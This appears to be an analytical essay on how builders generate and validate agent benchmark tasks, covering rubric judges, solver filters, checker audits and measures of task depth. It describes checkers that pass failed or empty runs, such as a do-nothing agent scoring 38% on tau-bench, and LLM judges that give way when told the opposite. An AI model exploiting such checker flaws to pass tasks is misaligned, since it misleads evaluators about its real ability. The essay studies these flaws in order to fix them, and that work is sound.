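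In *Odysseys*, a model writes 3 to 12 rubric items for each task, 6.1 on average. Each item states a requirement and how to tell whether the agent met it. One author checks all the items, and a model with web search compares them with the live sites. After a run, the judge grades each item separately. *Odysseys* reports that this agrees better with human graders than a single verdict on the whole run does. The strongest model tested had a success rate of 44.5%.

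They report both the average share of items that a run meets and the share of runs that meet them all. Together, these measures can show that two models with similar success rates differ in how close their failed runs came to completion. In OpenComputer, which also reports both measures, GPT-5.4 met an average of 88.4% of the criteria and completed 68.3% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 76.6% and completed 64.4%. On the tasks they failed, GPT-5.4 therefore met about 63% of the criteria on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only about 34%.

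Partial credit is less suitable as the main measure of office work, because averaging gives every rubric item equal weight. Suppose an agent writes an excellent report and sends it to the wrong client. If one of six rubric items checks the recipient, the agent would score 83%. An agent that sent the report to the right client but forgot the page numbers could get the same score.

Rubrics can include requirements that no keyword check can test. If Bob has to decline a customer's request, the rubric might require the email to refuse clearly, give the correct reason and offer an alternative. The judge could still overlook a wrong digit or a misspelled address, as AgentSynth's judge did when it accepted 12% of near-misses. It will also miss side effects unless a rubric item mentions them or it has access to the rest of the environment.

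An office benchmark could use both methods. For Bob's email, a program would check the recipient, the order number and the amount of any refund, and confirm that the agent had sent nothing else. An LLM judge would grade the refusal and the tone. A run that failed any of the program's checks, for example by emailing the wrong customer, could score zero even if the email was polite. A run that passed them could receive partial credit for the writing. Wei and colleagues propose a similar combination for tasks that depend on visual layout, and have kept their 17 excluded tasks as a starting point.

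## How do builders find out whether a generated task is solvable and fairly scored?

Builders mostly test a generated task by having agents or people attempt it. A successful run is good evidence that the task is possible. A failed run is harder to interpret, because the task may be impossible, the checker may be wrong, or the agent may not be good enough. A successful run doesn't show whether the checker would reject bad work, so builders need to test that separately.

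### OdysseyBench's filters

After dropping the tasks that their function library couldn't check, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 attempt each remaining task twice. o3 received the task description in one attempt and only the task intent and subtask instructions in the other. The subtask instructions list the facts that the chat is supposed to supply. They counted a task as valid only if o3 succeeded both times.

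The two attempts can reveal different faults. In the example about Dana's salary, suppose *K* left out the size of the raise. o3 could still succeed with *T*, which gives the figure of 20,000, but it would have to guess with *I* and *K*. If the checker looked in the wrong row of the spreadsheet, o3 would fail both times even if it did the work correctly.

In this test, o3 received *K*, not the dialogue, so it would still pass if the dialogue generator left out the raise. The test therefore doesn't ensure that the dialogue contains enough information, although Wang and colleagues say it does.

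The next filter could catch that mistake. Five separate GPT-4.1 judges read each intent and dialogue and voted on whether the two together contain every detail an agent needs, and whether the intent leaks details that should appear only in the dialogue.

| Majority verdict | OdysseyBench+ | OdysseyBench-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| No necessary detail is missing | 81.33% | 93.71% |
| The intent leaks nothing | 88.33% | 88.08% |
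| Both | 72.67% | 83.77% |

Wang and colleagues take pass rates above 70% as a sign of quality, but by the same figures the judges found a fault in 82 of 300 tasks in one half and 49 of 302 in the other. Those totals are the final sizes of the two halves, so the judges' vote seems to have been used only to measure quality, not to remove tasks. Of the two faults, missing details lower scores and leaked details raise them.

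Using five judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong as often as a single judge. The judges here may well share mistakes because they are copies of one model, which also wrote the dialogues.

Three native English speakers then reviewed and edited the intents and dialogues, and removed tasks that fell short. Wang and colleagues don't report how many tasks these annotators changed or whether the annotators repaired all 131 that the judges had faulted, and don't mention any human review of the success criteria at this stage.

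Two people attempted a random sample of Neo tasks using the same applications as the agents and passed 91.43%. Wang and colleagues don't state the sample size, but their pass rates for tasks with one, two and three applications (92.31%, 90.00% and 91.67%) fit 12 of 13, 9 of 10 and 11 of 12, which would make 32 of 35 tasks. A multiple such as 64 of 70 would fit equally well. If the sample was 35 tasks, the pass rate for the whole set could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. It is also unclear whether the failures came from human mistakes or faulty tasks.

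### How a solver changes the benchmark

Requiring a model to solve every task removes the tasks that are too hard for that model. Suppose a generator writes 100 tasks, of which 60 are easy, 30 are hard and 10 are impossible. On each attempt, o3 has a 90% chance of solving an easy task and a 30% chance of solving a hard one. If o3 must solve a task on both of two independent attempts, the filter keeps about 49 easy tasks and 3 hard ones. It removes every impossible task, but also about nine-tenths of the hard ones.

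The surviving tasks also suit o3 in particular, so the filter may have given it an advantage over models with different strengths, even though o3 passed only 61% of the finished Neo tasks.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is limited by what the model can do, but they say their annotators kept tasks that met the quality standards even though the model had failed them. This is a reasonable remedy, but they don't say how many such tasks there are. The evidence for these tasks is also weaker, because annotators judged them by reading, which makes it easy to miss an error such as a wrong row number in a checker.

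No task seems to have disappeared from OdysseyBench+, which has exactly as many one-, two- and three-application tasks as OfficeBench. Either the annotators restored every task that o3 failed, or Wang and colleagues applied the filter only to the new tasks. The second explanation seems more likely, because HomerAgents+ doesn't produce the *K* that o3 needed for one of its attempts.

### Several agents and five gates

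Builders can keep hard tasks by giving some of the solvers help. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent World Model in the Wild* for 341 tasks on simulated personal computers. Each task requires an agent to use websites, the command line and services such as messaging. The team used only open-source models to build the tasks, which are meant for training agents.

Six agents attempt each task, three of them with a hint. The pipeline draws them from 18 combinations of three models and six agent programs, so a task doesn't have to suit one particular solver. One success is enough to show that the task is possible, and the three attempts without a hint give an estimate of its difficulty.

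In one task, a technician needs a surge protector for a rack of equipment. Two products have identical specifications, and the agent has to use their photographs to tell them apart. One of the three agents given a hint completed the task, and none of the others did. A filter that required every solver to succeed would have discarded this task.

Each task must pass five gates, and the generator revises any task that fails one. To see what each gate contributes, the team generated training data with one gate removed at a time and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on each version. The last column gives the model's average success rate on four benchmarks. This average rose from 22.3% before training to 31.9% after training on data generated with all five gates.

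| Gate | Requirement | Revisions per task | Success rate without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge consistency | The checker, an LLM judge and a judging agent agree on all six runs | 1.09 | 22.6% |
| Initial unsatisfaction | The checker rejects the untouched environment | 0.05 | 24.1% |
| Task difficulty | At least one of the three agents without hints fails | 0.39 | 26.4% |
| Counterfactual probe | The judging agent keeps to the checker's verdict after being told the opposite | 0.18 | 27.9% |
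| Task solvability | At least one of the six agents succeeds | 1.16 | 29.3% |

The probe is there because language models tend to agree with what they are told. The pipeline uses the judging agent's feedback to repair checkers, so a judge that accepts a false claim could introduce new errors into them.

The training results are only a rough guide to the value of each gate. The initial-unsatisfaction gate caused about one revision for every 20 tasks, yet the success rate was 7.8 points lower without it. Such a rarely used gate seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, so part of it may come from chance variation between the training sets. The experiment also measures how useful the tasks are for training, not how fairly a benchmark would score them.

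Two later checks test quality more directly. Wang, Wu and colleagues ran 24 combinations of models and agent programs on the finished tasks, and each task was solved by at least one combination. On 100 randomly chosen runs, the checkers agreed with the majority of a group of judging models 95% of the time. That comparison wouldn't reveal mistakes that the checkers and the judging models share.

The five gates are expensive. About 53% of candidate tasks passed, and the generator read an average of 70 million tokens per task.

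### A checker that runs can still be wrong

*ScaleCUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop to generate training tasks for desktop agents. One agent writes a task and its checker, a second reviews the task and checker for ambiguity and faulty logic, and a third tries the task on a live desktop. The process produced more than 24,000 candidates, of which nearly 3,000 passed every filter.

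The team removed parts of this loop to see how many of the resulting checkers would still run. With the full loop, 94.5% of the checkers ran. That share fell by 32.2 percentage points without the LLM judge that reviews the tasks, by 16.4 without the agent that makes repairs, and by 8.3 without a set of fixed rules. Review and repair therefore produce more checkers that run, but a checker that runs can still give the wrong verdict.

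Lv and colleagues tested the checkers' verdicts by having experts inspect 160 runs, ten for each application area. The checkers agreed with the experts on 82.5% of all the runs and on 78% of the 100 from the OSWorld desktop. The published percentages and error counts also show how the checkers did on successful and failed runs separately.

| Area | Failed runs, according to experts | Of these, accepted by the checker | Successful runs, according to experts | Of these, rejected by the checker |
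|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets (Calc) | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Presentations (Impress) | 2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Documents (Writer) | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Email (Thunderbird) | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| All ten OSWorld areas | 18 | 9 | 82 | 13 |

In the four office programs, the checkers accepted six of the seven failed runs. Across all ten areas, they accepted half of the failed runs. A checker that accepted every run would have agreed with the experts 82% of the time, more often than the actual checkers did. After correcting for chance, the actual checkers' agreement with the experts is weak, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.31. Seven failed office runs are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show why builders need to test checkers on many failed runs.

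Checkers can also reject correct solutions. In *Veritas* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues had several coding agents write checkers for existing benchmarks. The agents didn't always deliver a checker, but when they did, its mistakes were mainly rejections of correct solutions. Lv and colleagues' experts also found more wrong rejections (17) than wrong acceptances (11), partly because many more runs succeeded than failed.

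### What audits of finished benchmarks found

Careful human review doesn't remove all of these faults. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built BenchGuard, which has a language model compare a task's instruction, reference solution, checker and environment. They applied it to ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects.

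In one task, the instruction named one data file for agents to analyse, but the reference solution read another. In a second, the instruction required a list of drugs in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the checker searched for ordinary drug names. Each part can look reasonable on its own. An office task could have the same fault if the chat specified one event title and the checker searched for another.

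Tu and colleagues also audited 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had independently found 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly, and five models together identified 20 for a total of $14.38. All five also found an issue the experts had missed, in which one reference solution silently dropped two samples.

The drawback is that the five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, many of them duplicates or minor warnings, and people still had to decide which were real. Tu and colleagues haven't tested the method on office or desktop benchmarks.

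A larger audit suggests that such faults are common. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged major issues in 25.7% of all tasks and 20.6% of those that test agents or tool use. Some of these findings are false alarms. When reviewers checked 11 findings on one benchmark by hand, they fully confirmed 8.

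*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs recorded as failures in five web and desktop benchmarks to check whether the agent had really failed. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

They concluded that 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%) were due to benchmark errors. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task asked the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. The error rate ranged from zero in 24 runs on WorkArena, a benchmark of business software, to about 22% on two of the web benchmarks.

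These labels depend on judgment and on the evidence available. Among the 104 runs that people reviewed, the share labeled as wrongly rejected ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across the four sets of labels. The two models found 14 and 10 wrongly rejected runs when they had screenshots, but only 8 and 6 without them. Builders who want others to check their scores therefore need to keep screenshots as well as a list of actions.

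As agents improve, faulty tasks account for a larger share of their failures. If 4 of every 100 tasks are broken or have a checker that rejects correct work, those tasks account for a tenth of the failures of an agent that fails 40, but half the failures of an agent that fails 8.

Dong and colleagues didn't examine any runs that had passed, so their study couldn't detect undeserved successes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found such successes in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist separates task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that a passing result indicates success. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven and flaws in outcome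 validity in seven.

Builders' simplest test is to run an agent that does nothing. In τ-bench's airline section, 38% of the tasks involve a request that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns an empty response passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o.

The flaw is in the checker rather than the impossible requests, because the checker doesn't require any evidence that the agent recognised them. If the agent also had to tell the customer why the change wasn't possible, an agent that did nothing would fail. The task would then pass the initial-unsatisfaction gate too, because that gate runs the checker on an unchanged environment with no answer.

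Zhu and colleagues also found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section no longer worked because websites had changed. OdysseyBench largely avoids this problem by keeping its files and applications in a container.

### Matching the checks to the faults

A builder can combine these methods so that at least one test would expose each kind of fault. The last column of the table compares the methods with what Wang and colleagues describe for OdysseyBench.

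| Fault | Check that would catch it | Used for OdysseyBench? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | Have several agents attempt it, some with hints, and have a person try it if they all fail | Partly: o3 attempted the tasks and people tried a sample |
| The chat omits a necessary detail | Give a solver the intent and the actual chat, then compare with a run from the full description | Partly: o3 received a list of facts, and judges read the chat |
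| The intent leaks details | Give a solver the intent and files without the chat, and investigate any success | By reading only |
| The instruction and checker disagree | Compare the instruction, reference solution, checker and environment together | Partly: o3's attempts could expose some mismatches |
| The checker accepts no work | Run it on the untouched environment | Not reported |
| The checker accepts incomplete or damaged work | Leave out one action from a correct run, or corrupt one file | Not reported |
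| The checker rejects correct work | Complete the task in several valid ways, and have people review disputed failures | Not reported |
| The verdict varies or the task stops working | Repeat identical runs, and test again after any change to the software | Not reported |

Zhang and colleagues used several of these tests to decide which existing checkers were reliable enough to use as a standard. Depending on the benchmark, they confirmed that a checker accepted the reference solution, rejected some other attempts and gave the same verdict three times. When a verdict contradicted what the builders expected, people made the final decision.

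They also tested the test runs by deleting one check at a time from the checker. If every run still gets the same verdict, none of the runs depends on the deleted check. In the task about Dana's raise, for example, a builder might delete the check on the meeting's end time and find that no verdict changes. The builder would then add a run in which the meeting ends at 15:00 instead of 14:30 and confirm that the full checker rejects it.

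Most of these checks take little enough effort to run on every task. Running a checker on an untouched environment requires no agent, and a program can delete an action or damage a file. People's time is better spent on tasks that no agent has completed. Most OdysseyBench tasks take few steps, so a person could carry out each task that o3 failed. The builders could then keep the hard tasks that the person completed, rather than relying on whether a task looks solvable.

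## When are generated tasks too easy?

A generated task can be solvable and fairly scored but still useless for comparing agents if nearly all of them complete it. A high pass rate doesn't prove that tasks are too easy, since the agents may be good. Comparing generated tasks with human-written tasks of the same kind is more informative. The OfficeBench family allows this comparison because GPT-4o has attempted the 300 original tasks, the same tasks with their details hidden in dialogue (OdysseyBench+), and the 302 tasks that HomerAgents generated (OdysseyBench-Neo).

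### Human-written and generated office tasks

The OfficeBench scores below come from tests by Wang, Cui and colleagues in 2024. Wang, Han and colleagues ran the OdysseyBench tests in 2025 and gave each agent the full dialogue.

| Tasks | Model | One application | Two | Three | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeBench | GPT-4o | 64.52% | 60.00% | 21.43% | 47.00% |
| OdysseyBench+ | GPT-4o | 47.31% | 42.11% | 15.18% | 33.67% |
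| OdysseyBench-Neo | GPT-4o | 75.00% | 47.89% | 45.61% | 51.99% |
| OdysseyBench+ | o3 | 72.83% | 70.53% | 30.36% | 56.19% |
| OdysseyBench-Neo | o3 | 68.33% | 60.56% | 59.06% | 61.26% |
| OdysseyBench+ | GPT-5 | 75.27% | 66.32% | 25.89% | 54.00% |
| OdysseyBench-Neo | GPT-5 | 61.67% | 56.34% | 53.80% | 55.96% |

GPT-4o passed more of the generated tasks than of either human-written set, and the overall figures understate the difference because Neo has a larger share of three-application tasks. If Neo had the same mix as OdysseyBench+, GPT-4o's pass rate would be

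(93 × 75.00 + 95 × 47.89 + 112 × 45.61) / 300 ≈ 55.4%

That is about 22 points above its score on OdysseyBench+ and 8 points above its score on OfficeBench.

The difference between Neo and OdysseyBench+ is clearest on tasks that need three applications. GPT-4o passed those tasks three times as often in Neo as in OdysseyBench+, and all ten models that Wang and colleagues tested did better on the Neo versions. Results are mixed on tasks that need one or two applications, and o3 and GPT-5 did worse on Neo.

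Adding a third application made the human-written tasks in OdysseyBench+ much harder, but often had little effect on the generated tasks in Neo. When tasks required three applications instead of two, the scores of GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-5 fell by 27 to 40 points in OdysseyBench+, but by only 1.5 to 2.5 points in Neo. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about 16 points in Neo. One possible reason for the small drops is that the third application in a Neo task often adds a short, separate job, such as one more calendar entry. Checking this would require going through the tasks one by one.

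Several other differences could affect the comparison. The OfficeBench tests used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the OdysseyBench paper doesn't specify a version. The two sets of tests may also have had different step limits, and the o3 filter may have removed some of Neo's hardest tasks.

OdysseyBench+ may also be harder than it should be. Hiding the details lowered GPT-4o's score by about 13 points compared with OfficeBench. Before the human editing, the GPT-4.1 judges found that 18.67% of the OdysseyBench+ conversations left out something necessary. If nobody had repaired those tasks, and GPT-4o would otherwise have passed 47% of them, the omissions would account for about 9 of the 13 points.

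Two graduate students passed 93.33% of the OfficeBench tasks they tried, and two annotators passed 91.43% of a sample from Neo. Both human scores are too close to the maximum to show which set of tasks is harder for an agent.

The narrow spread of the scores is more worrying than their level. On OdysseyBench+, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-chat, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 scored between 34% and 56%. On Neo, the same six models scored between 52% and 61%, and GPT-5 did slightly worse than GPT-4.1. A benchmark that gives very different models similar scores is of little use for choosing between them. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores mainly show how hard the tasks were in 2025.

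### How much difficulty the dialogue adds

Much of the work on Neo was meant to make agents search several days of conversation. Wang and colleagues tested how much of that conversation GPT-4o needs. They gave it only the top results from a search model, which ranked either individual messages or summaries of them by how closely their meaning matched the request.

| What GPT-4o received from the Neo dialogue | Approximate tokens | Pass rate |
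|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6,700 | 51.99% |
| The 5 best-matching messages | 90 | 14.57% |
| The 50 best-matching messages | 915 | 38.74% |
| A summary of each of the five days | 2,200 | 53.64% |
| The 25 best-matching summarized passages | 1,360 | 56.29% |
| The 50 best-matching summarized passages | 1,460 | 54.97% |

Searching for single messages worked badly. A vague request about a follow-up meeting shares few words with a message like "make it 14:00", and that message alone may not show which meeting it is about. To this extent, the dialogue does make the tasks harder.

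A summary about a fifth as long as the dialogue worked at least as well as the full text. The best result was 170 passes instead of 157, a difference that could be partly chance. Going from 25 summarized passages to 50 added only about 100 tokens, so 25 probably covered nearly the whole conversation. On OdysseyBench+, GPT-4o passed 33.33% of tasks with about 600 tokens of summaries and 33.67% with about 8,000 tokens of dialogue.

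A model still had to read the conversation to summarize it, so the summaries only moved the reading to an earlier stage. But most of the text is small talk that a summarizer can safely drop, which leaves the agent with a short list of facts and an ordinary office task.

Some of the failures that Wang and colleagues describe come from the dialogue. In one run, the agent missed a mention of `EmployeeTrainingManuals.docx` and never found the file. In another, it overlooked an instruction to analyze a relationship and had nothing to save. Other failures would have happened without any dialogue. One agent tried to create a PDF directly when it should have written a Word document and converted it. Another wrote its document before reading the PDFs it was supposed to draw on.

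Agents tested on OfficeBench made similar mistakes in 2024. They tried to edit PDFs directly, called operations that didn't exist, or read the same spreadsheet repeatedly. Tasks that are hard because agents make such mistakes may soon become easy, since an agent needs to learn only once that this software edits PDFs through Word.

The number of steps in these office tasks evidently leaves out most of what makes them hard, though Wang and colleagues take the 3 to 15 steps that most tasks need as a sign of complexity. Three-application tasks need an average of 11.7 steps in Neo and 12.7 in OdysseyBench+, but GPT-4o passed 46% of them in Neo and 15% in OdysseyBench+.

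### Work and depth

In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, released in November 2026, Huang, Hua and colleagues replace the step count with two quantities from parallel computing. Work is the number of operations a task needs when the agent already knows the full starting state. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent needs the last output to choose its next commands. They measured both on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure software or process files, so their figures don't describe office tasks.

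The formal definition of depth is

*D* = min<sub>*π*</sub> max<sub>*s* ∈ *S*</sub> *n<sub>π</sub>*(*s*)

*S* is the set of starting states that fit the instruction. These states may differ in file contents, software versions or default settings. A strategy *π* chooses each set of commands based on what the agent has seen so far, and *n<sub>π</sub>*(*s*) is the number of turns it needs from state *s*. Taking the maximum over the states prevents a strategy from getting credit for a lucky guess. Taking the minimum over the strategies then selects the strategy with the fewest turns in its worst case.

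A single turn may contain a whole script with branches and loops, so subtasks that depend on each other don't necessarily make a task deep. In the earlier example of choosing a room, booking it and emailing Dana, an agent that knew the file formats and could run code could do all three subtasks with one script, for a depth of one. If the spreadsheet of rooms instead referred to booking rules in a PDF, the agent would have to read the rules before deciding what to do, which would add at least one turn.

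To estimate depth, Huang and colleagues tell an agent how many turns it has and stop it when it has used them up.

1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash attempts the task twice with no special limit. If it fails both times, the task gets no estimate.
2. The model tries again with limits of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns, starting from the lowest, with up to two attempts at each. The lowest limit at which it passes is its estimate.
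3. GLM-5.3-Flash tries the limits below that estimate. If it passes at one of them, the lower figure replaces the first.

The second model is included because a model that habitually works in small steps makes tasks look deeper than they are. Huang and colleagues checked this with artificial tasks of ten easy steps, which a script could complete in two or three turns. With a limit of three turns, both of their models passed all 12 runs, while the older DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed none. They also encrypted the instructions for each step with the answer to the previous one, so that no script could work on later steps in advance. No model could then finish even six steps in three turns.

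Work is easier to estimate, and Huang and colleagues generally use the number of lines in the reference solution.

### What the audit of terminal tasks found

Huang and colleagues sampled 734 tasks from four generated datasets and two that people wrote or reviewed. The last column of the table describes tasks from their own pipeline.

| | Generated | Written or reviewed by people | Huang and colleagues' pipeline |
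|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved without a special limit | 296 | 105 | 54 |
| Share of these passed within three turns | 94% | 90% | 0% |
| Median lines of work | 68 | 17 | 315 |

The existing generated tasks involved four times as much work as the human-curated ones but were no deeper. In two of the generated datasets, models could pass nearly nine in ten of the solved tasks in one turn, without reading any output. One of these datasets is TMax, which reports an average of 16.3 turns per task. Of all the tasks that took DeepSeek six to ten turns with no special limit, more than half had a measured depth of one.

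About 90% of the human-curated tasks were shallow too, so these results don't show that generation makes tasks shallow. The method also leaves out the 333 sampled tasks that DeepSeek failed, and some of those may be deep. A task that an agent can finish in one turn isn't necessarily trivial. With only one turn, DeepSeek wrote about twice as much text as usual because it had to anticipate problems instead of looking for them.

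Depth helps predict which tasks are hard. On the human-curated tasks, other models passed deeper ones less often, even after allowing for the amount of work (a rank correlation of −0.31, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The number of turns an agent took did not improve the prediction once depth was known. Only tasks that were both deep and required a lot of work were unusually hard.

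Difficulty labels that models assigned during generation barely predicted pass rates. The correlations were between −0.07 and −0.11, compared with −0.46 for human authors' ratings of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A label such as "hard" describes the task the generator was asked for, which may not be the task it produced. Builders should therefore check any difficulty scale, including counts of applications or subtasks, against pass rates. Scores fell as AgentSynth's chains of subtasks got longer, so its levels track difficulty at least roughly.

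### Writing a task around its surprises

Huang and colleagues also built a pipeline for deeper tasks, called Depth. It starts from 136 environments that contain real software. In each one, an agent explores, chooses an overall goal and divides it into three to six segments. For each segment, the agent writes the instruction, carries it out, and only then writes the reference solution and the checks, based on what the software did.

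Every segment must contain a key step, where the usual approach fails in this environment and an agent can discover the failure only by running the commands. In the fourth segment of a task involving a plugin for network connections, the agent has to pack the installed files into an archive that will work elsewhere. An ordinary archive unpacks without an error, but the software inside still looks for files at the old location. The instruction states the required result but doesn't mention this problem.

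The next segment must use something that exists only after the key step. The last segment changes the whole system, for example by moving it to a new directory, and the earlier results must survive the change. A program then replays the full reference solution in a fresh copy of the environment and rejects the task if any check fails. Of the 136 attempts, 105 produced an accepted task, at about $1.08 each.

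Huang and colleagues tested whether the segments depended on each other by removing a key step from the reference solution and running the next segment anyway. That segment's checks failed in 421 of 500 cases (84%). An office benchmark with reference solutions could use the same test. In the meeting example, a builder would skip the choice of room and run the remaining actions. If the check on the email to Dana still passed, the email didn't depend on the room.

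Of the 54 tasks that DeepSeek solved, 44 had a measured depth of at least 40 turns. Handing out the segments one at a time accounts for at most six of those turns in each task. When Huang and colleagues merged the segments of 25 tasks into single instructions, 17 showed no decrease in depth, though for nine of these the evidence is only that DeepSeek couldn't finish within the original limit.

The tasks also separated current models well. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47%, GPT-6.1 Sol 44%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 40%, MiMo-V2.6-Flash 30%, GPT-6 Luna 20% and GLM-5.3-Flash 17%. Claude's figure leaves out 15 tasks on which it refused or returned nothing usable. The long format magnifies differences between models. Claude passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and GLM 74%, and over six segments those rates become

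0.88<sup>6</sup> ≈ 46% and 0.74<sup>6</sup> ≈ 16%

The method would be hard to copy directly in OfficeBench's environment. Real server software has many version conflicts and misleading messages, while the simulated office has 23 simple operations and few surprises beyond the detour for editing PDFs. Depth in an office task would have to come mostly from the files' contents, such as an invoice that contradicts the contract it cites or news of a moved meeting in an email. The turn-limit test would also need a different interface, because an agent limited to one operation per turn can't combine operations.

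### An author with more access than the agent

Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, attribute easy tasks to the abilities of the model that writes them. The model has to produce a reference solution as well as a request, so it can reliably write only tasks it can solve. If the tested agents have the same abilities, they will tend to be able to solve those tasks too. Wu and colleagues therefore give the task-writing model two advantages: written guides to each application, and programming libraries that can build the finished file without using the application.

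They used this method for 153 of the 255 tasks in their benchmark of desktop software, but they didn't generate a comparison set without the advantages. Their results for office documents give no sign that the author's advantages made the generated tasks harder than existing ones. Most of the tasks for the word processor Writer (35 of 56) were generated, while nearly all of those for the presentation program Impress (44 of 48) came from earlier benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.5% of the Writer tasks and 77.1% of the Impress tasks in at least one of three attempts, and all four models in that test did better on Writer. This is weak evidence because the programs also differ in other ways.

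Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) proposed the idea in *E-Bench* and tested part of it. Their benchmark has 323 tasks in simulated versions of three Tencent products: a game, a music service and Tencent Meeting. The meeting environment is close to office work, with 995 employees, their schedules, and rooms to book. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the tasks. Unlike the tested agents, it can query the whole database and run code that calls the product's functions in bulk.

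The author inspects the data, picks its targets, makes the changes and then writes a request for them. The request describes the targets by a rule instead of naming them. In a music task, for example, the user asks to add "the unavailable songs in my favorites", and the agent has to find those songs. Three strong models then attempt the task with the author's privileges, and at least two must reproduce the changes. Because these models have extra access, the filter can keep tasks that an ordinary agent would fail. Zheng and colleagues also discard tasks that a weak model solves easily.

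To see how much the missing tools mattered, Zheng and colleagues let the tested agents run code too. The agents still had no direct access to the database.

| Average over 11 models | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Success on all tasks | 54.6% | 63.9% |
| Success on Tencent Meeting tasks | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| Tool calls per task | 60.4 | 15.9 |
| Turns per task | 14.9 | 9.9 |

Every model improved, so part of the difficulty did come from being unable to run code. But on the meeting tasks, code removed only about 9 of the 41 points between the average score and 100%. The remaining failures could come from missing database access, poor reasoning or faulty tasks. A third condition in which agents could query the database would help separate these causes.

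The results also give an indirect idea of the depth of tasks that include meetings and calendars. Using code cut the number of tool calls by 74% but turns by only 34%, so a script could combine many of the calls, such as those that looked up the schedules of dozens of employees. The remaining ten turns don't measure depth, because nobody told the agents to minimize turns.

Giving the task author database access may mainly add work for the agent. With one query, the author can find every employee who has two overlapping meetings, while an agent without that access has to check hundreds of calendars. These checks are tedious, but none depends on the result of another. To add depth, the author would need to make later decisions depend on information that the agent must read and interpret.

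Wu and colleagues also overlook advantages that don't require extra abilities. The agent writing a task can choose the goal after seeing the outcome, as in AgentSynth, or discover a trap by running into it, as in the Depth pipeline. In both cases, it may write a task that it would have failed if given only the final request.

### Making an easy task harder

A builder can also start with easy tasks and make them harder. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) does this after choosing the sequence of operations that each task will require. Choosing the sequences first lets a builder cover more of the possible combinations of operations, because task writers who begin with a story tend to reuse the same few.

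Their method, TASTE, builds each sequence one operation at a time. The chance of choosing operation *t* after the previous two operations, *c*, is

*P*(*t* | *c*) ∝ [*S*<sup>+</sup>(*t* | *c*) / *S*<sup>−</sup>(*t* | *c*)]<sup>*T*</sup>

*S*<sup>+</sup> is how often *t* follows *c* in sequences that an LLM judge has found plausible, and *S*<sup>−</sup> is the same for implausible ones. For instance, the sampler soon becomes unlikely to produce a sequence that changes a reservation after cancelling it. The exponent *T* controls how strongly the sampler favours patterns that the judge has found plausible. After 3,000 rounds of sampling and judging, about 87% of the sampled sequences for an airline were plausible, compared with 7% of random ones. TASTE then groups 2,000 sequences by similarity and turns one from each group into a task.

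The first version of each task is deliberately clear and gives the user's wishes step by step. A model then makes the task harder without changing the correct actions. In one airline task, the customer originally supplies both reservation numbers and asks for the $50 compensation. In the harder version, he tells the agent to look up the reservations, claims a membership status he doesn't have, and demands $150. The model can also add decoys to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats.

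Keren and colleagues used TASTE to extend τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. With GPT-5.2 playing the customer, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 82% on the original airline tasks to 56% on the new ones, from 87% to 55% in retail, and from 94% to 61% in telecoms. The new tasks are also longer, which probably explains part of the drop. The reference solutions for the new airline tasks average 11.4 operations, compared with 2.8 for the original ones. In a separate comparison that kept the operations the same, success rates were 36% to 55% lower on the harder versions than on the clear ones.

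They also tried the method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated applications. Each agent attempted 24 original tasks, 50 generated tasks in their clear form, and the harder versions of the same 50.

| Agent | Original tasks | Generated tasks, clear form | Generated tasks, harder form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
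| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

In their clear form, the generated tasks were too easy for a benchmark because they showed almost none of the differences between agents seen on the original tasks. DeepSeek 3.1 solved half as many of the original tasks as Claude, but almost as many of the generated ones.

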